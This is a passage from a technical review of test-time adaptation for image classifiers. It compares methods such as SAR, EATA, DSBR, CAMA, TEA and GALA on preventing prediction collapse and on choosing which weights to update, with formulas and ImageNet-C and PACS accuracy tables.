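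4. It computes the gradient again at that point, returns to the weights it had before the uphill move, and takes the actual step there with the second gradient. This favours flat regions, in which a wrong step changes the predictions little.
5. It keeps a running average of the entropy. If the average falls below 0.2, it treats the model as collapsed and restores the source weights.

The uphill move is included because some confident predictions also have large gradients, and the filter misses them. Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with the images ordered by class.

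| Accuracy (%) | Vision transformer | Group-normalised ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 29.9 | 30.6 |
| Entropy minimisation | 47.6 | 24.6 |
| with the filter | 53.1 | 31.7 |
| with the filter and sharpness-aware step | 54.5 | 37.0 |
| with the filter, sharpness-aware step and recovery | 58.2 | 37.0 |

The averages don't show a few complete failures and rescues. Under shot noise, the transformer's accuracy was 1.9% with plain entropy minimisation, 35.7% with the filter and 47.6% with the sharpness-aware step. For the ResNet under fog, the filter didn't help (2.4%), but the sharpness-aware step raised accuracy to 49.3%. The recovery step helped the transformer only under snow and frost, where accuracy rose from about 20% to almost 50%. On a stream that mixed all 15 corruptions, the filter alone raised the transformer's accuracy from 16.5% to 55.2%, so which part matters most depends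 on the stream.

With test inputs in class order, the ResNet adapted with SAR was still less accurate than the source model on 4 of the 15 corruptions, including snow (23.9% against 40.4%) and elastic distortion (7.1% against 18.7%). SAR's recovery step never triggered, so a model can get more than 90% of its answers wrong without its average entropy falling below the recovery threshold.

Gradient clipping, which limits spikes by capping the size of each step, worked poorly when Niu and colleagues tried it on the transformer under shot noise. They chose the caps on that same test set, which favours clipping. A tight cap prevented the collapse but barely improved on the source model, because the steps were too small to change it much. With a looser cap, the model learned for a while and then collapsed. In the worked example, too, a smaller step would only delay the collapse, because its direction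 would be the same. SAR also has a size setting, the distance of the uphill move, but its accuracy stayed between 47.2% and 47.7% for any value from 0.03 to 0.1.

The extra running time is small. On Gaussian noise, 12,710 of 50,000 pictures passed the filter and needed two gradient computations each, and the whole run took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent.

### EATA and the question of uncertain inputs

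SAR took its filter from EATA, a method that Niu, Wu and colleagues had published the year before in their paper on adaptation without forgetting. EATA drops uncertain pictures mainly to save computation, and it also skips pictures whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones. To stop the model from losing what it learned in training, it adds a penalty to the entropy:

penalty = β · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

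Here θ_i⁰ is the value of weight i in the source model, θ_i is its current value, and F_i is its Fisher importance, an estimate of how much the predictions on ordinary data depend on that weight. Only weights with low importance can change much. The developer needs a sample of inputs without distribution shift to estimate the importances, and these experiments used 2,000 pictures.

With pictures in class order, Niu and colleagues measured 31.6% accuracy for EATA on the group-normalised ResNet and 49.9% on the transformer, better than Tent but below SAR's 37.2% and 58.0%. With one picture at a time on the ResNet, EATA reached 36.5% and SAR 34.5%. EATA lowered the transformer's accuracy under contrast changes from 43.9% to 21.7%, so its penalty limits how far the weights drift but does not rule out harm. The comparison is uncertain because the 2023 paper gives EATA's entropy threshold as 0.4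 × ln 1,000 in one place and 0.1 × ln 1,000 in another, and a stricter filter could change the results considerably.

Both methods try to avoid uncertain inputs. Nielen and colleagues object, citing earlier work by Press and colleagues, that high-entropy inputs are not always harmful, and that filtering wastes data where data are scarce, as in medicine. The two-class formula supports part of the objection, because a completely undecided prediction exerts no push. In the worked example with two noisy pictures, no entropy threshold would repair the model. The noisy pictures have an entropy of 0.48 and the B pictures, which would repair it, have 0.58, so a filter that keeps the B pictures also keeps the noisy ones. A stricter filter that drops both leaves at most the A pictures, which push towards A.

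Experiments on the filter have given mixed results. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, added an entropy filter to three losses. On CIFAR-10-C, the filter lowered accuracy with all three, by 0.4 to 0.6 points. On ImageNet-C, it raised accuracy by 1.1 and 2.5 points with two of the losses and lowered it by 1.8 points with the third.

A threshold that suits 1,000 classes may also fail with two. On three two-class medical tests, Nielen and colleagues found that SAR had exactly the same accuracy as the source model, with both a ResNet and a transformer. With two classes, the filter's published setting admits only predictions with an entropy below 0.28, and the recovery step resets the model when the average entropy falls below 0.2. If Nielen and colleagues kept these values, SAR may have classified a healthy model as collapsed and repeatedly restored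 the source weights.

Two alternatives, DeYO and COME, also focus on individual inputs. DeYO supplements the entropy filter with a test of how much destroying the shapes in an image changes the prediction. COME instead changes the loss. It computes entropy from a Dirichlet distribution, which represents both the class probabilities and the amount of evidence for each class, and gives less weight to predictions with little evidence.

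### Balancing the predicted classes

If the trouble starts with an over-predicted class, the program can act on that class directly. Nielen and colleagues do this with a method they call Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR). It uses every input and divides its entropy by the share of recent predictions that fell into the same class:

loss = average over the batch of H(x) / (K · P(x))

K is the number of classes and P(x) is the running share of the class predicted for x. An answer with a fair share of the predictions has a weight of 1. In the fog example, "geyser" has 25.5% of the predictions, so its weight would be about 0.004. In the worked example with two noisy pictures, the model answers A seven times and B five times, and the weights change the net push from +0.14 to −0.22, towards the repaired model. With a shift of 1.7 and no noisy pictures, the answers are evenly split at the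 start, so all the weights are 1 and DSBR would at first change nothing.

The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The source models' baseline accuracy is higher than in the 2023 paper, slightly for the ResNet (31.4% against 30.6%) and by about ten points for the transformer (39.8% against 29.9%), so the figures are best compared within the table.

| Accuracy (%) | Source model | Tent | SAR | DeYO | DSBR |
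|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, shuffled pictures | 31.4 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 44.1 | 49.7 |
| ResNet-50, class order | 31.4 | 30.3 | 37.8 | 44.1 | 46.8 |
| ResNet-50, one picture at a time | 31.4 | 30.8 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 41.6 |
| Transformer, shuffled pictures | 39.8 | 51.9 | 54.2 | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| Transformer, class order | 39.8 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| Transformer, one picture at a time | 39.8 | 51.7 | 56.2 | 61.8 | 58.2 |

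DSBR did best on shuffled images but worse than DeYO when a single class dominated each batch. These results use a long memory for the running share. With the shorter memory that Nielen and colleagues treat as the default, the transformer's accuracy on images sorted by class fell from 56.2% to 42.2%. In the medical tests, Tent's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, while DSBR never collapsed. But the tissue images were split almost evenly between normal and tumour. In a clinic where nearly all patients are healthy, most predictions should be "normal", and equal weights would work against that.

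ROID, an earlier method that also weights predictions for diversity, is an extreme case of this dependence on the stream. With the transformer, it scored 86.4% when pictures arrived in class order and 0.1% when they arrived one at a time.

### Repairing the features

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, extended SAR by looking for signs of collapse inside the network. They tracked two quantities in the features of the group-normalised ResNet. Redundancy measures how strongly different features vary together. Inequity measures bias towards some classes. To compute it, the program averages the features of many pictures and classifies the average, which should leave the model undecided:

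inequity = ln K − H(prediction for the average feature)

Inequity and redundancy were both higher at severity 5 than at severity 3 before any update. During a collapse, inequity grew at an accelerating rate from early on, while redundancy stayed level as long as accuracy was improving, then rose sharply.

One experiment tested whether the starting state matters by taking a few gradient steps that lowered both quantities before starting Tent on inputs with Gaussian noise, sorted by class. Tent reached 2.6% accuracy without these steps, 5.1% after two, 16.3% after four and 33.5% after six. This is stronger evidence than the recordings, because the experiment changes the supposed cause and leaves the entropy updates unchanged. The result fits the finding that the bias comes before the updates.

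The resulting method, SAR², adds penalties for redundancy and inequity to SAR's loss. Because a test batch may contain a single picture or a single class, SAR² computes the penalties from a stored average feature for each predicted class, which it updates as new pictures arrive. When pictures arrived in class order, accuracy rose from 37.2% with SAR to 51.7% with SAR² on the ResNet, and from 58.0% to 64.6% on the transformer. When they arrived one at a time, it rose from 34.5% to 53.8% on the ResNet and from 56.3% to 67.4% on the transformer. SAR² took 226 seconds to process 50,000 pictures, about twice as long as SAR.

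The gap was widest when the ResNet went through all 15 corruptions in class order without a reset. Tent averaged 0.4%, DeYO 9.7%, ReCAP 21.3% and SAR 27.4%, all below the source model's 30.6%. SAR² averaged 49.3%. The filters worked well on the early noise corruptions, where DeYO reached 47.8%, but failed later in the stream.

An older remedy, information maximisation, rewards confident individual predictions and a varied average over the batch. It raised Tent's accuracy on the ResNet from 25.1% to 38.2% in shuffled batches, while the inequity penalty raised it to 48.9%. Information maximisation probably did worse because its two goals conflict when a batch has far fewer pictures than classes. The probabilities for 64 pictures add up to 64, so a perfectly even average over 1,000 classes leaves each class with a total of 0.064, and no picture can have a confident prediction. The inequity penalty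 constrains only the average feature, so individual predictions can still be confident.

### Collapse in vision-language models

Models such as CLIP, which classify a picture by comparing its features with those of written class names, can collapse in the same way. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, tested Tent on seven of these models, and six collapsed. They attribute this to compression, in which corruption makes the features of different pictures more alike, so the same few class names are closest to many pictures. On CIFAR-10 pictures, Gaussian noise raised the average cosine similarity between the features of two pictures from 0.79 to 0.92. Across the 15 corruptions, the strength of compression had a correlation of 0.91 with the loss of accuracy before any update.

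Their propositions make the argument exact for an extreme case. If all features lie close enough to one direction, the model ranks the same class first for every picture. The average probability of that class is then at least e^(−L), where L is the average entropy. This means at least 61% at an entropy of 0.5 and at least 90% at 0.1. Real streams do not start in this extreme state. Before any update, CLIP classified 44.7% of the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and it could have got at most 10% right if it had ranked the same class first for every picture. The propositions therefore describe the end of a collapse more closely than its beginning.

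CAMA, their remedy, fixes a target for the mix of answers and then adapts.

1. On the first few batches the program changes no weights. It gives each class a score of 1/rank for every picture, so the top class scores 1 and the runner-up 1/2, and averages the scores. After some flattening, this gives an estimate π of how common each class is. Ranks carry less of the corruption bias than probabilities do.
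2. It compares the gradient lengths of the two terms in the loss below and sets the weight λ so that neither term overpowers the other. Small batches reduce λ, because their average prediction is unreliable.
3. On every batch, including those first ones, it takes a step on

loss = average entropy + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ π)

where p̄ is the average prediction of the batch and the KL divergence measures how far it departs from π.

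On the CIFAR-10-C corruptions where Tent collapsed with CLIP, the most common class made up 80.1% of predictions with Tent and 12.6% with CAMA. Accuracy was 43.7% without updates, 23.1% with Tent and 70.2% with CAMA. CAMA had the best accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. Both terms of the loss matter. Without the term that makes predictions confident and varied, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 34.9% to 16.4%, below the unchanged model's 24.5%.

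Kang and Guo also prove that a collapsed model cannot minimise their loss. The proof covers the worst case, in which all pictures receive identical predictions, and shows that the best such prediction gives every class some probability. But identical predictions still have the same top class, so the theorem does not guarantee varied answers, and the evidence for those comes from the experiments. The estimate π did as well as the true class frequencies, but the classes in the CIFAR benchmarks are equally common, and the flattening moves π towards equal frequencies. For streams in which neighbouring pictures tend to share a class, CAMA needs a memory of recent inputs.

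Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on features. The title of their paper refers to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in ordinary training, in which the features of each class gather tightly around the classifier's weights for that class. Neural collapse is unrelated to predicting one class for everything. They found that under a shift, the features of misclassified pictures drift from the weights of the correct class towards those of a wrong one. This nearly restates the error, because a classifier picks the class whose weights best match the features. Their finding that the drift grows with the severity of the corruption is more informative.

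Chen and colleagues' method, NCTTA, pulls each image's features towards the weights of the most plausible classes. It judges plausibility by distance as well as confidence, so that a wrong prediction does not set the target alone. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a transformer and shuffled images, it reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for Tent and 63.5% for DeYO. With one image at a time, it reached 59.7%, compared with 49.2% for Tent and 55.8% for DeYO. Adding only the pull to Tent raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the rest of the gain appeared only when the pull was combined with a filter and separate weights for each image.

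### Equal entropy, unequal accuracy

A model can avoid collapse and still perform poorly. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on zoom blur at severity 5, one image at a time, changing only the random seed between runs.

| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1 |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6 |
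| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5 |

The final entropies were almost the same, but the accuracies spanned 12 points, and the run with the lowest entropy had the second-worst accuracy. The weights also ended at different values, so entropy does not determine which of many solutions the updates reach. A user who watched only the entropy could not have picked the best run. Five runs on one corruption give only a rough idea of the spread, though Hwang and colleagues found an even wider spread in 100 runs per method under fog.

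Shamsi and colleagues respond by adapting several copies of the normalisation parameters on the same stream and averaging their predictions. They add a term to the loss that keeps the copies from becoming alike. Even without that term, a transformer using the averaged predictions was 2.2 points more accurate than with DeYO when images arrived one at a time.

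## Is it safer to update only normalisation layers or adapters?

A self-supervised loss gives a gradient for every weight in the network, but a method need not update them all. In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues list methods that update normalisation layers, prompts, low-rank adapters, the inputs or all the weights.

Wang and colleagues designed Tent to update only the scales and shifts in a model's normalisation layers. They argued that the weights are the model's only record of its training data during use, so changing them freely could erase what the model learned. They also argued that a step on all the weights is hard to control, because a deep network is nonlinear and has millions of them. Scales and shifts are few, and a layer's output changes linearly with them. Updating so few weights also makes mistakes easier to undo. In a ResNet-50, 53,120 of the 25.6 million weights are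 scales and shifts, so a device can keep a spare copy of them in 0.2 megabytes, while a copy of all the weights would take 102.

### Fewer weights and the direction of a step

According to Sun and colleagues, a short update step helps if the gradients of the main-task and self-supervised losses have a positive inner product. This product is a sum over weights, so each layer contributes one term, and freezing a layer removes its term.

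Suppose a network has three layers with terms of +0.5, −0.7 and +0.1. The terms sum to −0.1, so updating all three layers raises the main loss a little. Updating only layer 1 lowers the loss, and updating only layer 2 raises it seven times as fast as updating all three.

If the program picks one of the three layers at random, the expected term is a third of −0.1. The curvature term also splits by layer and shrinks to a third on average. Updating one random layer should therefore give about a third of the full update's benefit or damage, much as a shorter step would. Restricting the update turns a harmful step into a helpful one only if the program happens to update the layers where the gradients agree, and it cannot measure that agreement without labels.

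### What each set of weights can change

An example with two channels illustrates the differences. The clean values a and b are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A distribution shift distorts them, and the program may correct them either with a scale and shift for each channel or with a LoRA adapter. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W by W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r. Here r = 1. The table gives the total squared error of the two corrected channels.

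| What the shift does | Error without correction | Best scales and shifts | Best rank-1 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves both channels | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| adds half of b to a | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

Scales of 2 undo the halving exactly, while a rank-1 change can stretch only one direction and leaves the other halved. In a layer with 768 channels, doubling all of them would take a change of rank 768. A rank-1 change can remove the leak from b into a by subtracting half of the second channel from the first. Scales and shifts can't, because they treat each channel separately and can only shrink the contaminated one. LoRA usually has more weights than the normalisation layers, but each can make corrections that the other can't. In a deep network, scales in several layers can together do more than this example suggests, because each reweights the inputs to the next weight matrix.

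The table below gives weight counts for ViT-Base, a common vision transformer with 12 blocks and 768 channels. With 1,000 output classes, the model has 86.6 million weights in total.

| What the program updates | Weights | Share of the network | What the update can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten prompt tokens added to the input | 7,680 | 0.01% | add information that the image patches can draw on |
| Scales and shifts of all normalisation layers | 38,400 | 0.04% | stretch and move each channel |
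| LoRA of rank 8 on two attention matrices per block | 294,912 | 0.3% | mix channels along a few directions |
| Classifier | 769,000 | 0.9% | redraw the boundaries between classes |
| A small added network, 64 units wide, in each block | 1,189,632 | 1.4% | add a nonlinear correction to the features |
| One of the 12 blocks | 7,087,872 | 8.2% | change one stage of processing freely |
| Everything except the classifier | 85,798,656 | 99.1% | change all the features |

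LoRA has a peculiarity that matters when an update takes only a few steps. Developers normally start with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the adapter changes nothing at first. With B at zero, the gradient for A is also zero, and the first step changes only B. The weight matrix then moves by

ΔW = −η G AᵀA

where G is the gradient that a full update of W would have used. The factor AᵀA keeps at most r input directions, which the random start of A determines. Averaged over random starts, ΔW points along −G. A first LoRA step is thus a random slice of the full step on the same matrix, and on average it agrees or conflicts with the main task in the same way. The adapter limits how much the matrix can change but does not make the direction more reliable.

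### Evidence for changing few weights

Wang and colleagues used the same entropy loss to update different sets of weights. Updating only the last layer improved accuracy at first and then made it worse. Updating all the weights never beat the source model. They give no numbers for either result, so the size of the damage is unknown.

The last-layer result may occur because the program can lower the loss by scaling up the weights, without changing any answers. Suppose a two-class model has a logit gap of 1, which means 73% confidence and an entropy of 0.58. If the program multiplies the last layer's weights by 5, the gap becomes 5, the confidence rises to 99.3%, and the entropy, which is the loss here, falls by 93% to 0.04.

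Another of their experiments suggests that updating only scales and shifts adapts the model to the corruption rather than to individual pictures. They updated Tent on one set of corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures and tested it on another. When the two sets were the same size, the error differed by less than 0.1 percentage points from the error after updating on the test pictures themselves. Updating on the larger training set reduced the error from 37.3% to 34.2%. They did not repeat the experiment with all the weights updated, so it is unclear whether a full update would have fitted the individual pictures more closely.

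Updating all the weights can also be risky in supervised training. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) fitted pretrained networks to new labelled tasks and compared training all the weights with training only the last layer. Averaged over ten datasets, training all the weights gave about 2 points higher accuracy when the test data resembled the training data, but about 7 points lower accuracy under distribution shift. They attribute the drop to the random starting weights of the new last layer, which make the early gradients distort the features of the training inputs while the features of other inputs change less. Training the last layer first and then the whole network beat both methods.

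That mechanism does not apply directly to test-time updates, which start from a trained classifier, so the wrong signal would have to come from the self-supervised loss. Updating a full encoder can also be safe. Gandelsman and colleagues updated the whole encoder using masked reconstruction, taking small steps and discarding the changes after each image, and accuracy improved on all 15 corruptions.

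### When scales and shifts are not enough

On the synthetic-to-real benchmark VisDA-C, Wang and colleagues found the opposite of their ablation. Tent cut the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, and updating every layer except the classifier cut it further, to 39.6%. The frozen classifier may explain part of the difference from the ablation, since it prevents the model from raising its confidence by scaling up the last layer, although the encoder can still do so by enlarging its features. The type of shift also differs, as corruption mostly disturbs the appearance of a picture, while the step from rendered to real objects may require features that rescaling channels cannot supply. Wang and colleagues concluded that the best set of weights to update may depend on the loss.

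Liu and colleagues, who developed TTT++, more directly blamed restricting which parameters are updated. In their tests on VisDA-C, the error was 48.1% with updated normalisation statistics, 42.7% with Tent and 25.0% with SHOT. SHOT freezes the classifier and updates the rest of the model, using the model's own predictions as labels and rewarding predictions that are individually confident and varied overall. The error on trucks was 99.5% for the source model, 98.9% for Tent and 43.3% for SHOT, and on bicycles it was 88.7%, 78.0% and 13.6% respectively.

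SHOT and Tent differ in their loss as well as in which weights they update, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the choice of weights. Liu and colleagues' methods are more informative because they all update the whole encoder. Feature matching alone was only three points better than Tent, and switching to the contrastive loss improved results by another 14. In the Tent experiment, unfreezing the encoder while keeping the loss fixed improved results by 6 points.

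Updating only the normalisation layers can also do harm, because these methods usually replace the normalisation statistics before any gradient step. *TEA* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A batch-normalised ResNet-18 trained only on cartoons averaged 34.0% accuracy on the other three styles. Replacing the statistics reduced this to 24.9%, and Tent raised it only to 25.7%. On photographs and on sketches, all six methods compared did worse than the source model. Freezing most of the weights did not protect the model, because the new statistics changed the scale of the inputs to every frozen layer.

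### A small set can still collapse

Updates that change fewer than 1% of the weights can still make a model predict the same class for every input, as Tent does on severely corrupted streams. This can happen in a vision transformer because its last normalisation layer feeds the classifier directly. The classifier scores class k by the inner product of the features with a weight vector w_k, so adding c · w_k to the layer's shift raises the score of class k by c‖w_k‖² and changes the score of any other class j by c(w_j · w_k).

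Let k be the class with the longest weight vector. Then ‖w_k‖² is larger than w_j · w_k for every other class j, unless another class has the same vector. If the shift in the final normalisation layer is set to c·w_k with a large enough c, the model predicts k for every image, and its entropy approaches zero. Changing only these 768 numbers can therefore bring Tent's loss close to its minimum while making the model useless. Freezing the other 86 million weights removes other ways to reach this state but doesn't prevent it.

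This kind of harm may appear late. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) tracked the running error on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian blur. The error began to rise after 10,000 to 20,000 images for both Tent and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, so a test on a few thousand images would have missed the harm.

### Separating the loss from the weights

The cleanest way to find out what matters is to fix one of the two and vary the other. Yuan and colleagues did this for normalisation layers with their method, TEA, which changes the same scales and shifts as Tent but replaces the entropy. They define the energy of a picture as

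E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_c(x))

where f_c(x) is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. The energy is low when at least one logit is large. An update has three parts.

1. The program starts from random noise and changes it over 20 small steps, each with some added noise, towards lower energy. The result is a set of artificial pictures that the current model treats as typical.
2. It computes the energy of the test pictures and of the artificial ones.
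3. It takes a gradient step on the scales and shifts that lowers the energy of the test pictures and raises that of the artificial ones.

Without the artificial pictures, the model could lower its energy everywhere by raising all its logits, without changing any of its answers. The table shows average accuracy over all 15 corruptions and five severities for a group-normalised ResNet-50. All three methods update only scales and shifts.

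| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 78.7 | 55.0 | 26.6 |
| Tent | 77.3 | 56.3 | 26.7 |
| SAR | 78.8 | 55.3 | 27.1 |
| TEA | 83.1 | 59.7 | 30.4 |

On CIFAR-10-C, updating the same small set of weights lost 1.4 points with one loss function and gained 4.3 with another. On the mildest brightness change, TEA did not improve results and sometimes made them slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues also describe its sampling of artificial images as slow and unstable.

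Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on three of the four styles in PACS and tested it on the fourth, with 60 runs for each test style. Their loss penalises differences between a picture's features and an altered version of those features. A small network sets how much each difference counts, and during training they adjusted it so that the gradient of this loss resembled that of the labelled loss. At test time they kept the loss and changed only which weights it could update.

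| Accuracy (%) by test style | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 83.3 | 76.0 | 94.4 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| Batch normalisation layers | 81.8 | 75.6 | 94.4 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Whole encoder | 83.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 77.4 | 83.0 |
| Newly added blocks | 84.7 | 78.0 | 94.5 | 78.2 | 83.8 |

Updating the normalisation layers was the only choice that lowered the average, and updating the whole encoder barely changed it. The differences are small, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points, but they contradict the idea that updating normalisation layers is always the cautious option.

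The best result came from new blocks added after training. Chen and colleagues insert one after each of the network's four stages. A block applies five rounds of ReLU(a · h + b) to each feature h, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The scales a start at 1 and the shifts b at 0, so a new block passes non-negative features through unchanged. Like a normalisation layer, it treats each feature separately, but it can also cut off values beyond a threshold. The network's original weights and normalisation layers stay unchanged.

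With the added blocks, entropy minimisation reached 82.4% and rotation prediction 82.1%, against 83.8% for the learned loss. Much of this gap existed before the test-time updates, because the learned loss had already improved the features during training. Entropy minimisation started from an ordinarily trained model at 81.4% and the learned loss started from 82.8%, so both gained 1.0 point at test time.

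These controlled comparisons used convolutional networks of 18 or 50 layers, so the size of the effects may differ in transformers, which are larger and use layer normalisation.

### Choosing the layers to suit the shift

The best layers to update may depend on the kind of shift. In their work on surgical fine-tuning, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained selected layers on a small amount of labelled data from the new distribution. Training only the first layers, which process raw pixels, worked best for image corruptions. Training only the last layer worked best when the relation between features and labels had changed.

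In *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern without labels. They updated one of the four blocks of a ResNet-18 at a time and froze the other three. The best block to update differed between shifts within the same dataset, and between losses on the same shift. A fixed rule such as "always update the early layers" would therefore fail in some cases.

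To choose layers during use, they proposed GALA, short for gradient-aligned layer adaptation. For each layer, let d be the total distance and direction in which its weights have moved since a recent reference point, and u the update that the loss now proposes. GALA computes

cos α = u · (u + d) / (‖u‖ ‖u + d‖)

and updates only the layer with the highest value, provided that it exceeds 0.75. If no layer does, the program skips the update. Suppose a layer has moved 3 units in one direction. A proposed step of 1 unit in the same direction scores 1, and a step of 1 unit at right angles scores 0.32. Just after the reference point moves, d is zero and any update scores 1, so the program updates all layers on the first input. It sets a new reference point every 20 inputs, which lets the weights change direction when the data do.

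The table gives results for SHOT with a ResNet-18 on four datasets where the model must recognise objects in a style or at a location missing from its training data. AutoRGN, a method from the work on surgical fine-tuning, takes larger steps in layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights.

| Accuracy (%) | PACS | VLCS | Terra Incognita | Office-Home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
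| Source model | 81.0 | 75.1 | 40.8 | 62.2 | 64.8 |
| All layers | 83.5 | 66.2 | 33.8 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| AutoRGN | 84.1 | 69.8 | 37.4 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| GALA | 83.9 | 76.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 66.4 |

With the same network and loss, updating all layers helped on PACS and Office-Home but seriously hurt performance on VLCS and Terra Incognita. GALA, which selects the layers to update, kept nearly all the gains and avoided the losses. In a separate comparison, average accuracy was 68.6% when updating one selected layer and 66.5% when updating every layer that passed the selection test.

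Sahoo and colleagues then selected the shifts where the choice of block mattered most and compared several strategies on them. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on the original kind of data after the updates.

| Blocks updated | Accuracy on the new data (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 53.6 | 31.3 |
| The worst one, chosen with labels | 43.5 | 39.9 |
| One at random | 53.1 | 13.1 |
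| GALA's choice | 59.4 | 9.3 |
| The best one, chosen with labels | 64.1 | 28.7 |

Updating a random block did as well on the new data as updating all four, and more than halved the forgetting. This fits the three-layer calculation, in which random freezing acts like a shorter step, preserving more of the source model without improving the updates. Updating the worst single block did worse than a full update on both counts, so changing less of the network does not guarantee less damage. Because Sahoo and colleagues chose shifts where the blocks differed strongly, the gaps are larger than they would be on typical data.

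On a stream that ran through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, updating all layers with SHOT raised the error from 43.5% to 89.3%, about the level of random guessing among ten classes. With GALA, the error was 20.5%. GALA prevented the collapse, but the model may not have gained anything from learning, because Yuan and colleagues reached 20.4% with new normalisation statistics alone on what appears to be the same source model, which also started at 43.5%. When GALA was used with pseudo-labelling, which trains the model on its own confident answers, the error was 28.7%.

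GALA's test measures whether updates agree with each other, but updates that agree can still be wrong. If a stream of foggy pictures pushes the model towards over-predicting one class, every update points roughly the same way and scores close to 1. Neither the gradients nor the past movement of the weights contains any information about the correct answers.

*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives the encoder several alternative layers and, for each batch, chooses the one with the smallest entropy gradient, on the reasoning that this layer needs the least adaptation. It then shares part of the update with the other layers so that they do not become outdated. However, a small gradient is ambiguous, because a collapsed model also has one.

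### Prompts and updates without gradients

In a vision transformer, a prompt is a few extra tokens that enter with the image patches. Test-time updates change only the values of these tokens and leave every weight of the network frozen. Because the patches exchange information with the prompt in every block, a few thousand numbers can influence the whole computation. Deleting the tokens restores the source model exactly.

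A prompt is also small enough to optimise without gradients. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), lists FOA (forward-optimisation adaptation) as one of the few methods that avoid backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients. FOA generates several candidate prompts, runs the model with each, scores the results and moves its search towards the best-scoring prompts. This suits devices that can run a model but cannot compute gradients through it, but it needs several forward passes for each batch.

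Searching this way rules out gradient spikes, but the model can still collapse if the score rewards only low entropy. FOA therefore adds a term to its score that penalises features whose statistics differ from those of a small sample of ordinary data collected before deployment.

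## Should an update be kept for the next input or thrown away?

An online update is kept for later inputs, so it also changes the model's answers to them. Whether those answers get better or worse depends partly on how similar the later inputs are to the one that caused the update.

### How an update on one input reaches another

Take a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and let δ be the gradient of the self-supervised loss with respect to the layer's output for the input x. The gradient with respect to W is then δxᵀ, so one step on x gives

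W′ = W − η δxᵀ

For another input z, the output of the layer changes by

W′z − Wz = −η (x·z) δ

Since δ is computed from x alone, the step moves the outputs for z and x along the same line. The change is proportional to the inner product x·z for z and to ‖x‖² for x, with the same constant, so the change for z is x·z/‖x‖² times the change for x.

Suppose the layer has a single output and weights (1, 0). A step on x = (2, 1) adds 0.1x to the weights, making them (1.2, 0.1). The table shows the error when every correct output is 0.5 above the old output, so that the step goes in the right direction, and when every correct output is 0.5 below it.

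| Input | Inner product with x | Output before → after | Error, correct output higher | Error, correct output lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (2, 1) | 5 | 2 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Similar input (2, 0) | 4 | 2 → 2.4 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.9 |
| Dissimilar input (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.55 | 0.5 → 0.45 | 0.5 → 0.55 |

The similar input gets 80% of the benefit or damage, and the dissimilar one gets 10%. But the inner product also grows with the length of the input. The input (5, −5) points in the same direction as the dissimilar one but is ten times as long, so its output changes by 0.5, the same as for x.

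Nonlinear networks confine an update better. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, analysed a two-layer network of ReLU units with random weights. The fraction of the change that reaches z is approximately

(x·z + 1)/(‖x‖² + 1) × (share of the units active for x that are also active for z)

If the similar input above shares 90% of the active units and the dissimilar one 40%, they receive 75% and 10% of the change. In simulations on two artificial datasets, the size of the change fell steadily with distance from x in ReLU networks, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14. He and Su used labelled updates, but the formula does not depend on the loss.

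The 1 in the formula comes from the bias, a number the layer adds for every input. The shifts in normalisation layers work the same way. If a step on x changes a channel's shift, every later input receives that change in full, however little it resembles x. This helps when all inputs share the same corruption, but it also means that a harmful update on one odd picture affects unrelated pictures.

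### What keeping updates gains

Niu and colleagues compared MEMO, which restores the source weights after every image, with SAR, which keeps its updates. Both methods received images from ImageNet-C at severity 5, one at a time. The running times are for the group-normalised ResNet-50 on one GPU.

| | Source model | MEMO (discards) | SAR (keeps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, vision transformer | 29.9% | 39.1% | 56.3% |
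| Accuracy, ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 31.2% | 34.5% |
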